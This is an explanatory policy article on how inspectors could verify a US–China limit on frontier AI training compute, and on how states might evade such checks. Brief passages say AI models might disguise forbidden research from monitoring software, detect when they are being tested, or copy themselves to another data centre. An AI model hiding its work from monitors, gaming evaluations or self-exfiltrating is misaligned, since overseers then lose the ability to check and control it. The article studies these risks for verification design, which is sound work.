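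Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it, since repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original. If a company declares a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and saves 1,000 copies of the model at even intervals, the training between one copy and the next takes 5 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand chips could repeat that in about 35 hours, so inspectors could check ten of these intervals in about two weeks.

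Verifiers would always need to know which weights, if any, a training run started from. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then start a second run of the same size from the finished weights. Each run would be legal on its own, but the model would have been trained with nearly twice the permitted compute.

Re-runs also don't give exactly the same numbers, because hardware introduces small differences. Inspectors have to accept some mismatch, and a skilled cheat would try to produce a false record that stays within that margin. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem.

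They also suggest two kinds of device that countries could add to existing data centres. Sensors would measure power use and similar quantities, so that inspectors could estimate the total computing a site had done. If inspectors estimated 10²⁶ FLOP and the owner had records for only 6 × 10²⁵, the owner would have to account for the rest. Network taps would record the data that chips exchange, which would help inspectors check whether the chips were doing the declared job. Both devices have the advantage that nobody has to trust the chipmaker.

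### Whistleblowers, interviews and spying

The secret mine would have none of these devices, but it would need people to buy the chips, install the cooling and write the training code. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests paying people who report a hidden project and offering asylum to them and their families. He cites an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

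The formula for chips gives a rough idea of how well whistleblowing might work. If 200 people know about the mine and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 18%. The 200 decisions wouldn't be independent, though, because the same threat could silence everyone, and a government would pick people it trusted. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

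Anyone in China or the United States who told the other country's inspectors about a secret data centre or a classified project could be prosecuted for espionage. An agreement would have to make such reports legal in both countries, which each government's security services would probably resist.

Inspectors could also interview staff, as the treaty banning chemical weapons allows. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites with or without an agreement, but showing the other government what they have found may reveal how they found it.

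### Checking without learning secrets

An inspector who looks closely enough to rule out forbidden training may also learn commercial or military secrets. A company's model weights and training methods are worth billions of dollars, and a military data centre might be analysing satellite photographs of the inspector's own country. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security tradeoff and regard it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

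Software could do part of the inspection. Both sides first read a checking program line by line. The program then runs on the owner's private data and releases only the result, such as "this run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP". Unlike a human inspector, it can't retain anything else. Ben Harack (2026, in *AI Verification*) describes a demonstration in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran mutually inspected code on one another's private data.

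Methods of this kind can use confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's recent chips that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. Harack thinks it is good enough for commercial models. But its designers did not intend it to withstand attacks by a great power, and he doubts it would stop a determined American or Chinese attempt.

To protect state secrets, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would jointly build and guard. Each country's own chips would produce fingerprints of their work, much like Shavit's hashes. The chips' owner would later bring the underlying data to the neutral centre, where a program would check whether the data matched the fingerprints and whether the work complied with the rules. Each side would see the result but not the other's data.

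The inspectors' tests may also need to be kept secret. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knows the questions in advance can train the model to pass.

Even this would still require giving inspectors a list of data centres' locations and sizes, which would also be useful to anyone planning to sabotage a rival's AI. A government that expected sabotage might leave its most important site off the list to protect it, and if the other side found the site, the omission would look exactly like cheating.

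### How a fixed limit becomes outdated

If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the rate behind the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP will become steadily easier to get round:

| Years after signing | Compute for the same ability | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days | Power those chips draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 10,000 | 10 MW |
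| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 96 days | 3,300 | 3.3 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 32 days | 1,100 | 1.1 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 days | 370 | 0.4 MW |

After three years, training an equally capable model takes one twenty-seventh of the compute. A country that could barely have trained the forbidden model in 290 days could then train one as capable in 11. It could also train more slowly, using 370 chips in a building that no satellite would pick out. A project that small is outside the scope of Baker and colleagues' study, which deals with thousands of chips running for several months.

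If the two governments kept the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, companies would eventually be legally training models as capable as those that take 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. If they cut the limit by two-thirds every year, they would have to keep agreeing to ban training that had been legal the year before.

A lower limit would make random checks harder but not impossible. The number of checks rises roughly as the limit falls, so they would require about 160 inspectors instead of Shavit's six, still fewer than the IAEA has. A lower limit would hamper the search for hidden chips far more. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that as dangerous runs get smaller, countries can still monitor known chips and track new ones but lose the ability to find hidden ones.

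The threefold rate is uncertain. Scher cites research showing that some of the most important improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a cheat with 370 chips would gain less than the table suggests. He also guesses that banning research into such improvements would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. But AI systems that do research could speed up these improvements, and an agreement signed after AI had become good at this work would start from a worse position.

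A growing supply of chips also makes a pause harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause by two rivals, assumes that computing power doubles every six months while frontier development stands still. At the start, the trailing country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need less than six months. The leader therefore has less and less time to discover a secret project and respond, so it needs more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

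Gan assumed the values behind those results, so 19 months is not a forecast. The reasoning still seriously challenges proposals such as the AI Futures Project's plan for a five-year pause starting in 2035. A pause that also capped chip production would avoid part of the problem, since a cheater would have fewer new chips.

### Why superintelligence research is harder to check

Most supporters of a compute limit want to prevent dangerous AI, and the limit is only a proxy for that goal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a compute limit because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule that governments could check. A ban on superintelligence would have to cover research that may never come near 10²⁶ FLOP.

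A company could set 10,000 copies of a permitted model to work on inventing a better training method. From the outside, this would look like ordinary customer use, because the chips process and generate text in both cases. Scher considers using software to scan all the models' inputs and outputs and flag forbidden research. But the models might disguise their work, and running them takes so few chips that the software would have to cover almost every cluster in the world. It would also scan many private conversations.

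Experiments can be very small. Scher cites a study which found that developers could have come up with about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s' worth without monitoring. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret project would eventually need a large test, which would be easier to detect. Scher suggests reviewing the code of every big declared run for methods that nobody had openly used before, which could stop a cheat from using an idea developed in secret in a monitored data centre.

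Agents would also reduce the number of people who know about a project. If a secret laboratory needed 20 people instead of 200, each with a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of a report would fall from 87% to 18%. People object less to constant surveillance of an AI system than of a scientist, which Scher sees as a small compensation.

A model can also become more capable after its main training. A company with a model trained within the limit, on 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could use another 10²⁴ to teach it to carry out long research projects. That would take three days on 10,000 chips, and the total would still be within the limit. Or the company could give the model better tools and let it work a hundred times longer on each problem, which uses no training compute. Among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a numerical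 limit on training added later, at 10²³ FLOP.

Testing models might reveal an unexplained jump in ability. But AI models can increasingly detect tests, and nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a particular ability. Testing also requires access to the model, which inspectors won't have if the project is secret.

### What older arms treaties suggest

Shavit compares chips with the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The same machines can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, depending on how long they run and how engineers connect them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks that countries use centrifuges only for peaceful purposes. Because of this similarity, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one at a time.

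The comparison with nuclear inspection is encouraging for declared sites but less so for secret ones. An inspector can wipe a surface in an enrichment plant and find particles of uranium that the operator shouldn't have. A finished training run leaves no such residue, and its product is a file. Unlike uranium, an AI model could also copy itself to another data centre, which would move the most valuable part of the project without a physical shipment.

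The START treaties are a closer political parallel than the IAEA's inspections, because the treaties were between the two strongest rivals. The United States and Russia each let the other inspect its missiles in return for knowing that the other was keeping to the same limits. Washington and Beijing would need the same kind of exchange, which an arrangement like the IAEA's would not give them because it mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons.

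The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. According to Harack and colleagues, one reason is that the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. The Soviet Union signed the convention but kept running a huge biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Countries took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they insisted on solving verification first. It lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has ever done so.

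A limit on frontier training would have to be verified, as in the chemical example, because both governments think the winner of an AI race could gain a decisive advantage. Bessent would be very unlikely to accept an unverified promise from China. An unverified pledge might be enough for a narrow rule, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. That ban would meet Amodei's condition that cheating must not bring an overwhelming advantage.

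### American doubts about enforcement

Senior officials told the Los Angeles Times anonymously that an agreement couldn't be credibly enforced or verified. On 8 September 2026, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

Verification could test his prediction about Beijing. If the Chinese didn't pause, inspectors would have a good chance of finding out, at least for large runs at known sites, and the United States could resume training. But an American president would have to accept Chinese inspectors in Virginia to get American inspectors into China. In the Los Angeles Times, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI calls for such mutual monitoring. Neither Bessent nor the anonymous officials have said publicly whether they would allow it.

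NIPP (2026), an American national security think tank, objects that China has a long record of taking the benefits of trade agreements and then using its power to stop other countries from enforcing its obligations. Better sensors would not prevent this. If inspectors discovered the 100,000-chip run on day 10, they would have 19 days to persuade Beijing to stop it, while a trade dispute can last for years.

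An AI agreement would have an advantage over a trade agreement, because a country that discovers cheating can respond by resuming its own training and doesn't need a court to rule in its favour. That threat is credible as long as the cheat is not already too far ahead. With 290 days, the other side could investigate and negotiate before responding, but with 11 it might have to act on suspicion alone. The speed of detection therefore matters as much as its accuracy, and both get worse if the limit stays fixed.

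### What works now and what needs years of work

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that countries couldn't reliably verify rules on data-centre computing if the rules took effect immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, they expected only limited verification even after five years, because an AI system in a drone is small and mobile, and its owner wants to keep it secret.

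The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | When it could work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Now | Mainly legal protection for the people who talk |
| Electricity records and tracking of new chips | As soon as governments and companies cooperate | Agreement on access |
| Network taps and power sensors | Perhaps months to build, longer to install everywhere | A proven way to work out what the chips did |
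| Partial re-runs | After more research | Tests that expose faked records |
| New security features in chips | Several years | Designs that both countries trust, in enough chips to matter |
| A neutral data centre | Several years | A site, and security that can resist both governments |

The two large studies from 2025 differ a little on network taps and sensors. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort could design, build and install these devices in as little as several months, partly because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to find ways round them until researchers have made substantial progress. Their caution seems right for a treaty, since the devices would have to withstand a government's best engineers. But a voluntary trial in one American and one Chinese data centre would need less security, and it would show what the devices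 miss.

Harack wrote in April 2026 that a complete verification system would still take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A model that now takes 10,000 chips 290 days to train would then take them little more than a day. Governments that started work on verification only when they wanted a limit would therefore have to detect far smaller projects than those in today's proposals. This is a good reason to build the tools early, as the laboratories' employees asked in July. IFP also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

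Counting chips is the most urgent of these tasks because it gets harder with each chip sold. Both governments could begin by registering new AI chips at home and asking large owners to declare the chips they already have. Neither would have to share its register until the two had an agreement that needed verifying.
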